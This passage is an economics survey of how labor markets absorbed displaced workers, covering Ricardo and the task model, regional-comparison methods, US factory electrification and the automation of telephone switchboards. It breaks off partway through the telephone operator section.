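# How well labor markets have absorbed displaced workers: electrification, computers, the China trade shock and AI

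## The claim that markets absorb displaced workers, and how it can be tested

In labor economics, *displacement* is the loss of a job or task because a machine, computer program or import replaces it at lower cost. *Absorption* occurs when the displaced workers, or the young people who would have taken their jobs, move into other work. Economists have argued for two centuries about how reliably absorption follows displacement. The optimistic position, called *smooth adjustment* here, is that displaced workers regain comparable work and pay within a few years, without lasting loss to them or their region.

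The United States has gone through several large displacements of workers since 1900, including those from the electrification of factories, the automation of telephone switchboards, the computerization of routine work and the surge of Chinese imports after 2000. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed the urgency of the old argument over how strongly and how quickly new jobs appear. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, traces most of the disagreement about AI and work to that argument and to a dispute over how fast AI improves and spreads.

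### The claim at its strongest

The case for smooth adjustment is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. If a machine halves the cost of making shoes, competition pushes down their price. Customers may then buy more shoes, so the factories need nearly as many workers as before, or they may spend the savings on other things, whose producers have to hire. Workers are also needed to build and repair the machines, and some of the new spending goes to products and services that did not exist before. Employers who are short of workers offer higher wages, and workers move to those jobs without anyone having to plan it.

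The broad record fits the claim that markets absorb displaced workers. About 41% of American workers farmed in 1900, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 2% in 2000, according to White House figures cited in Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026). According to Tawil, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Unemployment rises in recessions and falls in recoveries, but it shows no upward trend after two centuries of machinery. If nothing had replaced the work that machines took over, most adults would now be idle.

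That is strong evidence about the number of jobs, but much weaker evidence about what happened to the people who lost them. The farm share took a century to fall, long enough for much of the change to happen between generations, with farmers staying on the land until they retired and their children leaving for the city. Quartz credits the move into other industries to displaced farm workers "and their descendants", but the descendants' jobs don't show whether the displaced workers themselves found new work.

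### From Ricardo's machine to the task model

The mechanization of cotton production was an early test of the claim, with mixed results. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) recount in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of labor in the early 1700s, but only 300 hours by about 1795, with power-assisted machines. Some hand spinners lost their work, but cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers because looms still ran by hand. Weaving was easy to learn and could be done at home, and many former spinners took it up. Weavers prospered from about 1780 to 1800. Then factories adopted the power loom. The real wages of handloom weavers fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, and they had few other trades to turn to.

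The economist David Ricardo probably formed his early views in the good years. *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* later set out the reasoning he had once accepted. If better machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings while demand only doubles, some stocking makers will lose their jobs. But the capital that paid their wages still exists, and its owner, who wants a return on it, will use it to hire the same amount of labor to make something else.

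In the book's third edition, of 1821, he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to say that he had been wrong. In his counterexample, an employer has £20,000 of capital, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 spent each year on wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, leaving a profit of £2,000. One year the employer has half of them build a machine, and ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000 profit, £5,500 remains for the next year's wages, down from £13,000. His capital and profit are unchanged, but the demand for labor has fallen by more than half.

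Ricardo concluded that workers who thought machinery harmed them were not merely prejudiced. His follower J. R. McCulloch replied that if so, the laws against the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines, were "a disgrace to the Statute book" (quoted in the notes to Ricardo's *Works and Correspondence*). Acemoglu and Johnson infer from the timing that the weavers' distress changed Ricardo's mind, but they concede that nobody has found exactly when he changed it.

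Ricardo's calculation assumed that wages come out of a fixed stock of capital, an idea later economists dropped. Two qualifications in the same chapter have held up better. He expected cheaper goods to make saving easier, so that new capital would in time rehire some or all of the workers. His pessimism also depended on inventions arriving suddenly, which he admitted he had assumed for the sake of clarity. He wrote that real "discoveries are gradual" and mostly affect where new capital is invested, leaving existing jobs in place.

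Keynes (1930) also centered his argument on speed in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He popularized the term "technological unemployment" and attributed it to people discovering ways to economize on labor faster than they find new uses for it. He called this "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that living standards in advancing countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. He did not say how long the phase would last for any one worker.

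The modern version of the argument is the task model of economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. It treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. In the model, a new technology can change the demand for labor in several ways.

- **The displacement effect.** Automation moves some tasks from people to machines. For any given amount of output, firms need less labor, and workers' share of income falls.
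- **The productivity effect.** Costs fall, so firms sell more and customers have money left over. Demand rises for the tasks that people still do, in the automating industry and elsewhere. The boom in handloom weaving after spinning machines arrived is a clear case.
- **The new-task effect.** Inventors and firms come up with tasks in which people have the advantage over machines. This raises the demand for labor and also raises workers' share of income, which the productivity effect on its own does not do.

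Total wages equal output multiplied by labor's share of it, so growth in output can offset a fall in labor's share. If output is 100 and labor's share is 60%, total wages are 60. If automation cuts the share to 54%, output must grow by 11% to keep total wages at 60. If output grows by only 3%, total wages fall 7%, to about 55.6, unless new tasks raise labor's share back to a little over 58%.

In this model, the worrying technology replaces people but saves little. In Tawil's example, four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers. Output per worker rises, but groceries hardly get cheaper, so shoppers have almost nothing extra to spend elsewhere. Acemoglu and Johnson call such technology "so-so automation", according to Quartz. More generally, output per worker can rise while an additional worker becomes less valuable to an employer.

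The model improves on the older optimism because it makes the good outcome depend on new tasks arriving in time, which it does not guarantee. In Britain, Acemoglu and Johnson date the wide spread of new tasks to after about 1850, decades after the weavers' wages collapsed. The model also does not track who does the new tasks, so total wages can recover completely even if employers fill the new jobs with people who never held the old ones.

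### Three meanings of "smooth"

Much of the disagreement about past episodes comes from confusing three tests. The whole-economy test is whether total employment and average pay recover. The place test is whether the towns and regions that lost the jobs recover. The incumbent test is whether the *incumbents*, the workers who held the affected jobs when the shock began, get back to comparable work and pay.

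An economy can pass the whole-economy test and fail the incumbent test completely. Imagine 1,000 workers, 100 of them in a skilled trade that a machine wipes out. After two years all 100 have found other jobs, at lower pay because their old skill is now worth nothing. Cheaper goods have meanwhile raised what everyone else's wages can buy. With pay in constant prices, the accounts look like this:

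| | Jobs before | Average pay before | Jobs after | Average pay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | 100 | $60,000 | 100 | $42,000 |
| Everyone else | 900 | $50,000 | 900 | $53,000 |
| Whole economy | 1,000 | $51,000 | 1,000 | $51,900 |

Employment has fully recovered and average pay is up nearly 2%, but every displaced worker is 30% poorer and may stay so until retirement.

If those 100 workers had all worked in one town with 250 jobs, and the new jobs had opened in a distant city, the national figures would be the same, but the town would have lost 40% of its employment. A town can also regain its jobs through new employers and younger workers while its former craftsmen stay out of work. Employment has then recovered for the town but not for the incumbent workers. *Entering cohorts*, the people who reach working age during or after the shock and choose their first jobs with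 it in mind, can account for much of the adjustment in national statistics.

Whether the claim holds depends as much on the time allowed as on the group of workers examined. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who accept that the Industrial Revolution greatly raised laborers' wages in the long run but say that, by many estimates, this took longer than an average working lifetime. A weaver who was 30 in 1810 could have died before seeing those gains.

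### How economists measure displacement

Economists compare areas or occupations that a shock hit hard with others that it hit lightly, and look at how the two groups diverge afterwards. They use this comparison because they can't observe, for example, how many jobs there would have been in the twentieth century without computers.

This requires a measure of *exposure*, meaning how open each area, industry or occupation is to the shock. *Robots and jobs*, a summary of Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on industrial robots on the website of the Washington International Trade Association (WITA), describes the usual method. It measures exposure by commuting zone, a group of US counties within which most people both live and work. For each industry, researchers multiply the national increase in robots per thousand workers by the industry's share of the zone's jobs, then add up the results. If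 car plants nationally gained ten robots per thousand workers and all other industries gained one, a zone with 30% of its jobs in car plants would score 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. A zone with 5% in car plants would score 1.45. The job shares should date from before the shock, since later ones would already reflect the response to it. Researchers also have to rule out other reasons the exposed zones might have been declining.

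A good comparison of this kind answers the place test fairly directly. With records that follow named individuals over time, it can also answer the incumbent test. It cannot by itself answer the whole-economy test, because what it finds is a gap between the more exposed and the less exposed. Two countries can show the same gap and have very different totals:

| | Change in jobs, exposed half | Change in jobs, unexposed half | Gap | National change |
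|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | −3% | +3% | 6 points | 0% |
| Country B | −8% | −2% | 6 points | −5% |

In country A, displaced workers moved and found jobs. In country B, lower spending in the exposed half eliminated jobs in the other half too. A researcher who knew only the employment gap between the two halves could not tell which of these had happened.

The economist Benjamin Moll, in the lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, writes this "missing intercept problem" as an equation. His main example is government spending, but the form carries over to jobs. Let *y* be the change in employment in one region, *x* that region's own exposure and *X* the average exposure of all regions. Then

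*y* = α + β*x* + γ*X*

where β is the effect of a region's own exposure, γ is the effect that reaches every region through trade, migration and prices, and α is a constant. The true national effect of the shock is (β + γ)*X*. But *X* is the same for every region at a given time, so a comparison between regions recovers only β. Multiplying β by national exposure, as people often do to get a headline number of jobs lost, quietly assumes that γ is zero.

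*The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (Albrecht, 2025) gives a more everyday example. A person who stands up at a concert sees better than the person behind, but that doesn't mean everyone would see better if everyone stood up.

The missing term can be large, and it can be positive or negative. Albrecht reports on two models of the surge of Chinese imports that try to go beyond regional comparisons. One estimates that the surge reduced total US employment by 2.2 million jobs, and the other that it added about 1.5 million. For AI, Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, found that employment and wages fell more in commuting zones with more AI adoption. Huang then built a model of the national economy. For each additional firm in a thousand that adopts AI, the model gives a change of between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points in the national employment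 rate, the share of the working-age population with a job, depending on how much AI saves on costs. The local finding is solid enough, but it doesn't establish whether AI raises or lowers employment nationally.

*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) also points out that successful absorption can make the damage look bigger in comparisons between occupations. Suppose two occupations employ 100 people each, and only one is exposed. If ten people leave the exposed occupation and all find work in the other, the first shrinks by 10% and the second grows by 10%. The measured gap is 20 percentage points, although nobody is out of work.

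This matters most for a *general-purpose technology*, one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions, as electricity and the computer did. Workers can move to other industries when a shock hits only theirs, but they have fewer places to go when a technology reaches nearly every industry. Albrecht's argument implies that the outcome then depends less on how easily workers switch sectors than on how readily people move between working and not working. A trade shock is not a general-purpose technology, but it belongs in the same test because cheaper imports eliminate jobs much as cheaper machines do, and the displaced workers must look for new jobs in the same labor market.

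## The electrification of American industry, 1900 to 1940

The average American manufacturing industry had less than 0.005 horsepower of electric motors per worker in 1890, 0.5 in 1910 and 1.8 in 1940, according to *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020). The motors replaced some skilled trades, while new power lines brought factory jobs to counties that had depended on farming. Economists can trace both changes in unusual detail because researchers have access to census records from these years that include people's names. But they know much less about what happened to the workers whose trades the motors replaced.

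### From one steam engine to many motors

A steam-powered factory usually ran on one large engine, which drove the machines through shafts and belts. These lost energy over distance, so owners crowded the machines around the engine. Electricity removed that constraint, as Benetti explains in *The Social Consequences of Technological Change* (2026). Once a factory could buy cheap and reliable current, each machine could have its own motor, and owners could arrange the floor in the order of the work. A part passed from one fixed workstation to the next, and each worker did one operation on it.

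This layout changed which workers factories needed. Under the old system, a craftsman might know how to make an item from start to finish. The electrified factory relied more on *operatives*, semi-skilled workers who ran a machine or repeated one step, and on clerks and managers to run a larger plant. Operatives needed less training than craftsmen and less coordination with the people beside them.

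### David's delay and the evidence for early gains

Electric motors were useful, but national output per worker did not jump soon after factories could buy them. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), at a time when computers had spread through offices without any visible rise in productivity. He argued that electricity had followed the same course. Replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor saved little. The large savings required new buildings, new machines and managers who understood them, and these took decades to spread from one kind of firm to another. Using national data, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts later found that electricity made a sizable contribution to productivity only from 1920, some forty years after the first power stations.

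For workers, a delay of that length would be a mercy, since much of the adjustment could then happen between generations.

Fiszbein and colleagues suspected a simpler cause, that in most places electricity was at first too expensive to be worth adopting. Hydroelectric plants produced the cheapest electricity, but early transmission lines could not carry it far. Using a 1912 government map of plants with at least 1,000 horsepower, they found that electricity was cheaper, and factories used more of it, up to about 70 km from a plant. They then compared industries inside and outside that radius from 1890 to 1940, in 134 urban areas that held between a third and a half of American manufacturing in most years.

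A plain comparison of counties would mislead, because a county with a big river may have other advantages. So they added a second comparison, between industries that had used a lot of power in 1890 and industries that had used little. For each census year they estimated

*g* = *b* × *H* × *N* + industry effect + county effect

where *g* is the growth since 1890 in output per worker for one industry in one county, *H* is the horsepower that industry needed per unit of output in 1890, and *N* is 1 if the county's center lay within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant and 0 otherwise. The industry effect removes anything that happened to the industry everywhere. The county effect removes anything that happened to all industries in the county. The remaining term, *b*, picks up the extra growth of energy-intensive industries near cheap power.

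As a hypothetical example, suppose that near a hydroelectric plant, output per worker grew by 40% in flour milling, which needed a lot of power, and by 25% in an industry that needed little. Farther away, the figures were 30% and 26%. The gap between the two industries is 15 percentage points near the plant and 4 points farther away, so the estimated effect of electricity is 11 points.

The estimates compare an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use with one at the 25th. Nearby hydropower gave the first industry an extra productivity gain of 4% by 1900 and about 11% by 1920, and the advantage lasted until 1940. The 1900 figure deserves more caution than the 1920 figure, because the average industry in 1900 had only 0.07 electric horsepower per worker, which is not much to produce a 4% gain. When the researchers dropped the comparison between counties and compared only industries, the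 gains did not appear until 1930, as in the older literature.

So the delay David described holds for the country as a whole, but much less for factories that could get cheap electricity. For example, a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, installed electric motors in 1894 because the river bank was too steep for it to use water power directly. The motors were reportedly at least six times as powerful as any General Electric had built. Energy-intensive industries near hydropower also bought more machinery per worker and changed their mix of occupations within about ten years, so a craftsman there could see his trade reorganized while national statistics hardly changed.

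### Why employment grew in some markets and not in others

Fiszbein and colleagues find that the industries that gained most from cheap power also added jobs on average, after adjusting for each industry's size in 1890. Without that adjustment, the employment gains are much weaker. On balance, the new jobs paid less than the old ones. Labor's share of the value produced also fell, though that estimate is statistically clear only for 1920.

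The average combines very different results across industries. The researchers divided the industries in each county by average firm size in 1890. Output and employment both grew strongly in industries with small firms. In those with large firms, output per worker rose quickly but employment grew little or not at all.

Their explanation depends on prices. Say a plant needs ten workers to make 100 crates a week, and new motors let nine workers make the same amount. In a market with many small competitors, firms soon pass the saving on to customers through lower prices. If customers then buy 15% more, the plant needs 9 × 1.15, or a little over ten workers, and nobody has to leave. But a firm that dominates its market can keep its price the same and take the saving as profit. Sales then stay at 100 crates, and one of the ten workers loses his job.

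This is the productivity effect of the task model, and the split shows how much it depends on competition. But the researchers could not observe prices or profit margins directly, so they used firm size as a stand-in. In the small-firm markets, where jobs grew, output per worker showed no significant gain until 1940. Fast productivity gains and job growth mostly happened in different markets, so the results give little support to the idea that labor-saving machines created enough demand to rehire the workers they replaced. Because the estimates compare places, some of the new jobs near hydropower may also have been taken from competitors elsewhere.

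### From farms to factories

The most thorough study of how workers moved between industries is *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2020), which examines the occupations of men aged 16 to 65 in nearly all US counties from 1910 to 1940. It measures electrification by the length of high-voltage line in each county, which averaged under 3 km in 1910, 15 km in 1920, 122 km in 1930 and 209 km in 1940.

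Utilities may have preferred to build lines where factories were already growing. To get around this, the researchers used *hydroelectric potential*, an engineering estimate of how much power a site could generate given its slope and stream flow. Trains could carry coal anywhere, so long-distance lines mattered most for bringing power out of remote river valleys. Counties within 50 miles of good sites therefore got more line because of their geography. The researchers measured how occupations changed with only the part of grid growth that hydroelectric potential predicts.

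Each additional 100 km of power line raised the share of operatives among working men by 0.86 percentage points and cut the share of farmers by 0.72 points. The totals below apply these effects to the average county, weighted by population, where the grid grew by about 400 km.

| | Share of working men, 1910 | Share, 1940 | Change | Change due to electrification | Part of the change explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
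| Operatives | 11.7% | 18.2% | +6.5 points | +3.5 points | 54% |
| Farmers | 23.5% | 12.2% | −11.3 points | −2.9 points | 26% |
| All manufacturing | 15.8% | 22.9% | +7.1 points | +2.5 points | 36% |
| All agriculture | 36.7% | 21.3% | −15.4 points | −3.7 points | 24% |

These figures come from the latest version, dated October 2020. In the 2019 version, the rise in operatives was 3.3 points (50.5% of the national change) and the fall in farmers was 2.1 points (18.1%). The result for farmers is less settled than the result for operatives, which barely changed between versions.

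Both figures depend heavily on the method. Based on a simple correlation between power lines and occupations, electrification would explain only 9% of the rise in operatives and 5% of the fall in farmers. The researchers infer that the grid tended to expand in counties where factory work would otherwise have grown slowly, so a simple comparison would understate its effect. Extending the county results to the nation also raises the missing intercept problem. The researchers assume that few workers moved between counties, and they call the national shares a rough calculation.

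The effects came almost entirely from rural counties. In the most densely populated seventh of counties, which already had electricity by 1910, more power lines made no clear difference to the mix of jobs. Electrification was a fairly benign shock for local areas, because factory jobs came to the same counties where farming was shrinking, and a farmer's son could take one without moving away.

The share of farmers could have fallen as it did between 1910 and 1940 with hardly any farmer changing jobs in mid-career. It shrank by about 2.2% of its level each year. If men work from 16 to 65 and their ages are evenly spread, about 2% of them reach the end of their working lives each year. Almost the whole decline could therefore have come from older farmers leaving work without younger ones replacing them.

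It is also unclear whether farmers who moved to factory jobs came out ahead, since they gave up a fairly stable and independent position to start near the bottom in an industry with high turnover. In an earlier draft of the same study, Gaggl and colleagues judged that farm laborers who became factory laborers or operatives did gain, because farm wages collapsed relative to factory wages in the early 1930s.

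### The loss of mid-skill jobs

Skilled manual workers were the most at risk inside the factories. Gray (2013), in *Taking technology to task*, matched occupations to descriptions of their tasks and found that electrification went along with more demand for clerical, numerical, planning and people skills, and less demand for jobs that relied on dexterity, which were in the middle of the skill range. Electrification favored the less skilled among blue-collar workers, but the more skilled across manufacturing as a whole, because office work grew. These are correlations, but Fiszbein and colleagues found much the same with their hydropower comparison, in which craftsmen's share of factory jobs fell and the share of low-skilled production workers rose.

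Gaggl and colleagues seem to contradict this, since in their data each 100 km of power line also raised the share of craftsmen by 0.4 points. But they measured that share among all working men in a county, not just factory workers. A farming county that acquires its first factories will gain some craftsmen even if each factory employs fewer of them than it would have under steam power. So a carpenter or blacksmith who lost his job in an old industrial city might have found work that used his skill in a newly electrified county, if he heard of it and was able to move.

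The new factory jobs often went to people other than the displaced craftsmen. Benetti compared the same industries in counties that gained electricity earlier and later, leaving out the largest cities. After electrification, immigrants' share of manufacturing workers rose, especially the share from Southern and Eastern Europe, and the share of US-born white workers fell. Benetti found no matching change in the makeup of the counties' populations. This is good evidence that electrified factories absorbed newcomers, but it doesn't show that they moved their craftsmen into new jobs.

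### Concrete plants in the Depression

The clearest case of electricity destroying jobs is the concrete industry. Morin's *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption* uses the original census forms that concrete plants filled in for 1929 and 1935. The plants had about 13 workers each and bought nearly all of their electricity from the grid. Ready-mixed concrete hardens within hours, so plants had to be close to their customers and were unlikely to have chosen their locations for cheap power.

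To isolate the effect of cheaper electricity, Morin compared states that generated it from coal with states that generated it from water. Hydroelectric plants already captured about 90% of the energy in falling water, so they had little room to improve. Coal plants captured only about 25% of the energy in coal, and engineers were finding ways to raise that. Electricity prices therefore fell faster in coal states such as New Jersey than in hydroelectric states such as California, for reasons unrelated to the demand for concrete.

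Where electricity became cheaper, concrete plants installed more electric machinery and produced the same output with fewer workers. Cheaper electricity accounted for 15% of the industry's job losses over the period, and the effect was stronger in counties where the Depression was worse. Morin links this to the idea that firms install labor-saving equipment during slumps, when they have idle capacity and making changes disrupts less production.

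Fiszbein and colleagues cite this result as evidence about the cement industry, and suggest that jobs fell there because a few large firms controlled it. But cement and concrete are separate industries, and a concrete plant with 13 workers looks more like the small firms that, by their account, should have been hiring. Their explanation might still hold if each town had only one or two concrete plants. It seems more likely that lower costs could not raise sales when so little was being built. In that case, demand mattered as much as competition.

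In an earlier version, *The Labor Market Consequences of Electricity Adoption*, Morin took the findings as support for the theory of technological unemployment. They show that firms in one industry cut jobs and did not expand, but plant records cannot show whether the men who left found other work.

### What happened to the displaced workers

To learn that, researchers have to find the same person in successive censuses by matching name, age and birthplace. Gaggl, Gray and Morin were the first to attempt this for American electrification, in *Technological Revolutions and Occupational Change* (2015), a preliminary draft. They linked white men aged 18 to 60 between the censuses of 1920, 1930 and 1940, and compared counties where the electric grid expanded with counties where it did not, again using hydroelectric potential to isolate the grid's effect.

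Men who started the 1920s in a county with an expanding grid were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to have lost their employment by 1930 than men elsewhere, whose rate was about 20%. For the 1930s the difference was about 1 point. Among men who had jobs at both dates, electrification did not, on average, change the earnings rank of their occupations. Farm workers who found new work were an exception, moving up nearly two places on a 60-place scale. Electrification also made farm workers 17 points less likely to stay in agriculture over the 1920s, so some of the shift off the land did happen within careers.

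This is the most direct American evidence on incumbents, and it is weak. Only about one man in five could be matched, and those who report their age consistently from one census to the next may be better educated than the rest. In counties without grid expansion, the job-loss rate falls from about 20% in the 1920s to about 4% in the 1930s, even though the Depression should have raised it. This suggests that the measure is not comparable between the two decades. The earnings scale ranks occupations, so it misses pay cuts among men who stayed in the same occupation. The comparison also covers all the men in a county, which dilutes any harm to the craftsmen whose work the motors took over. No published study seems to follow those craftsmen as a group.

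Evidence from Sweden is more encouraging. *Like moths to a flame* (Jayes, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Lund University, studies a high-voltage line that the Swedish state completed in 1921 to join two hydroelectric stations. People born in parishes along the line earned about 30% to 45% more in 1930 than people born in similar parishes nearby, and workers with low incomes and little schooling gained the most. But the study compares people by birthplace at a single date and does not follow them through electrification, so it cannot distinguish young men who went straight into electrified workshops from older men who had lost a trade. The 1930 data also cover only about 30% of parishes and leave out people who earned too little to report income for tax. Sweden was also becoming more equal in these years for other reasons, and its unions were growing.

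The same thesis reviews 114 works of historical research on technology and job loss before 1980. It concludes that displacement was often drawn out and costly for workers. Because the review looked for works about displacement, it can show that such cases occurred but not how common they were.

The best evidence on individual workers comes from the ice trade, which electric home refrigerators destroyed. In the 1920s, icemen delivered blocks of ice to household iceboxes. About 9% of American households had an electric refrigerator just before 1930, about 30% in 1935 and 56% in 1940. Haustein (2025), in *Melting Opportunities*, used linked censuses to follow men in the ice trade who had sons. He compared them with workers in other industries, in counties where refrigerators spread quickly and in counties where they spread slowly.

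The spread of refrigerators made these men 11 percentage points more likely to leave the trade, and they suffered a lasting fall in earnings of about 12%. Younger fathers changed industry and took lower-paid occupations, while older ones had left the labor force a decade later. Employees looked for work elsewhere, while business owners either closed their businesses or became employees in the same declining trade. Sons who had been 6 to 9 years old were 20 percentage points less likely to be in school ten years later, and the drop was largest among those whose fathers had given up a business.

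Delivering ice took little formal skill, so the men did not lose earnings because years of training had become worthless. Even so, they fail the incumbent test. The census did not record wages before 1940, so the earnings loss is presumably based on typical pay in their new occupations, not their actual wages. Both the icemen study and the American grid study also leave out women, who are hard to match by name because they often changed their surnames at marriage. Telephone operators, whose jobs AT&T was automating in the same years, are the main group of women for whom there is good evidence.

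### The Depression and the two world wars

Much of this evidence comes from the 1930s, when finding a new job was hard for everyone. Comparing counties or industries removes the part of the slump that hit all of them alike, and Haustein checked that the Depression had not hit the ice trade harder than other industries. But these comparisons cannot remove the slump's influence on how the technology itself affected jobs. A concrete plant that gets cheaper power may expand during a building boom, but in 1933 it may have had no use for the extra output and laid off workers instead. Estimates from that decade describe what electrification did in a depression, and they may be a poor guide to its effects in a normal decade.

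The evidence conflicts on whether the Depression makes electrification's effect on job loss look larger or smaller. Morin found that cheaper electricity eliminated more jobs where the Depression was worse, but in the linked census data the grid's effect on job loss was smaller in the 1930s than in the 1920s. The Depression's effect on farming is just as hard to determine, because some people returned to farming to feed themselves, which slowed the decline in the number of farmers, while collapsing farm wages drove others away.

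The endpoints, 1920 and 1940, were also unusual years, which makes the results harder to interpret. The 1920 census came just after a war that had cut off immigration from Europe and filled factories with orders. Congress then restricted immigration in 1921 and 1924. With fewer newcomers competing for jobs, displaced workers probably found work more easily in the 1920s than they would have in most other periods. In 1940 unemployment was still high and many men were on federal work relief, so the number counted as re-employed depends on whether a researcher treats relief work as a job. A year or two later, war production put nearly everyone to work, so researchers cannot observe how long recovery would have taken in peacetime.

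That leaves the 1920s as the least distorted decade, and the limited evidence suggests that displaced workers had real difficulty even then. Job loss was higher in electrifying counties. Morin also cites a survey that the economist Isador Lubin published in 1929, covering more than 700 recently laid-off workers in Baltimore, Chicago and Worcester. Lubin found that they were struggling to get new jobs, even though they had been laid off before the Depression took hold.

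## The automation of telephone switchboards

In 1920 telephone operators connected nearly every call in the United States by hand. Over the next two decades the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which ran most of the network, installed machines that let customers in more than half of it dial local calls themselves. This is a cleaner test of how well labor markets absorb displaced workers than the electrification of factories, because the machines replaced a single task that made up most of one occupation, and researchers can find the date they took over in each city. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2024) uses those dates to study both the operators who lost their jobs and the younger women who would otherwise have become operators.

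### The operator's job and the dial

A telephone exchange served up to about 10,000 nearby subscribers, whose lines all ran to a switchboard. In a large exchange, an "A" operator saw a light come on, asked the caller for a number and passed the request to a "B" operator. The B operator rang the other subscriber and connected the call with a wire and a jack. The A operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. At busy times an A operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000, according to a government report cited in a companion study, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021).

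AT&T hired mostly young, white, American-born women and no Black operators until after 1940. In 1920, operators made up about 2% of all working women and 4% of young, white, American-born working women. Many more women passed through the job, because up to 40% of operators left each year. An exchange that needs 100 operators and loses 40 a year hires about 400 new women over a decade. By this reasoning, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 were operators at some point.

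With mechanical switching, each turn of a telephone's dial sent an electrical pulse down the line. The pulses moved a series of switches at the exchange until they completed a circuit to the right telephone. These switches handled only local calls, so AT&T still needed operators for long-distance, information and emergency calls, but its engineers expected to need up to 80% fewer operators in large cities.

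Preparing an exchange for dial service took two or three years. The local telephone company had to get regulators' approval, install the equipment, hand out dial telephones and print new directories. The *cutover* itself took a few minutes, as workers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the lines to the machine. A town of fewer than 100,000 people usually switched to dial all at once, while bigger cities converted in stages.

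### Ninety years to automate one task

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented mechanical switching in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and converted its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978. It took this long even though it had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had been testing automatic switches since the early 1900s. Feigenbaum and Gross give two reasons for the delay.

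One is that so much of the business depended on how AT&T switched calls. Their model treats the firm as a set of activities, such as billing, that all interact with call switching. In simplified form, the cost of one activity is

*cost* = 1 − ½*α*(*s* + *a*) − *βm*

where *s* is 1 if the firm has automated switching and 0 if not, *a* is the same for the other activity, and *m* is 1 if the two match, meaning that both are manual or both are automated. *α* is the direct saving from automating both, and *β* is the benefit of having them match. Suppose *α* is 0.20 and *β* is 0.15. With everything manual, the cost is 0.85. If the firm automates only the switching, the cost rises to 0.90, because the machine no longer fits the billing system. If it automates both, the cost falls to 0.65. So a machine that is cheaper than an operator can still be a bad purchase until the firm is ready to pay for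 changing everything around it.

Telephone numbers were one such obstacle. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a numeric dial had no way to enter the name. AT&T eventually matched letters to the digits on the dial, so callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name. It also needed new ways to monitor calls and help confused callers, jobs that the A operator had done along with connecting the call.

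The other reason is market size. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. In big cities, calls had to pass through more operators, and each operator had to learn more of the switchboard. If the savings from a machine grow with the number of possible connections, a network of 10,000 subscribers saves about 100 times as much as one of 1,000. AT&T converted its biggest markets first. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest.

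That pattern is good evidence for the second reason. The first is plausible but less well tested, because it rests on company records and a model built to fit them. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which might have made it slow to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, since the company could use spending on equipment to justify higher telephone rates. They add that automation took about as long under different regulation in Britain (1912 to 1976) and Australia (1912 to 1991). But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison is weak evidence of what competition would have done.

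### Slow for the country, sudden for the town

Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Nationally, the number of operators in the telephone industry still rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, because the network was growing while the machines spread, and then fell to 153,000 in 1940. The number of operators at AT&T did not peak until the late 1940s, at more than 350,000, according to *Telephone Operators*, an article on the engineering history website ETHW.

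When a town switched to dial, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80% and stayed down. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. An 18-year-old who became an operator in Lowell when Lawrence switched could have kept the job until she was 32, while a new operator in Lawrence might have lost hers within months.

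The speed of national adoption is therefore a poor guide to how much time a given worker has to adjust. The slow rollout did help by spreading the job losses over decades. It also left manual exchanges elsewhere that could still hire experienced operators, though only women who were able to move could take those jobs.

### What happened to the young women who came later

AT&T kept no central list of cutovers to dial service. Feigenbaum and Gross found a 1937 company document covering 164 large American cities, then read more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the cutovers in smaller cities. Local papers nearly always reported the event because readers had to know when to start dialing. The main analysis covers 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, 261 of which converted before the 1940 census.

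The researchers measured how young women's employment changed in a city after its cutover, and subtracted the change over the same years in cities of similar size that had not converted. This comparison would mislead if AT&T had chosen cities where jobs were about to become plentiful, but the evidence suggests it did not. Population explains when a city converted far better than anything else they measured, and young women's employment had not been rising faster in cities that were about to convert. Controlling for expected job growth did not change the results.

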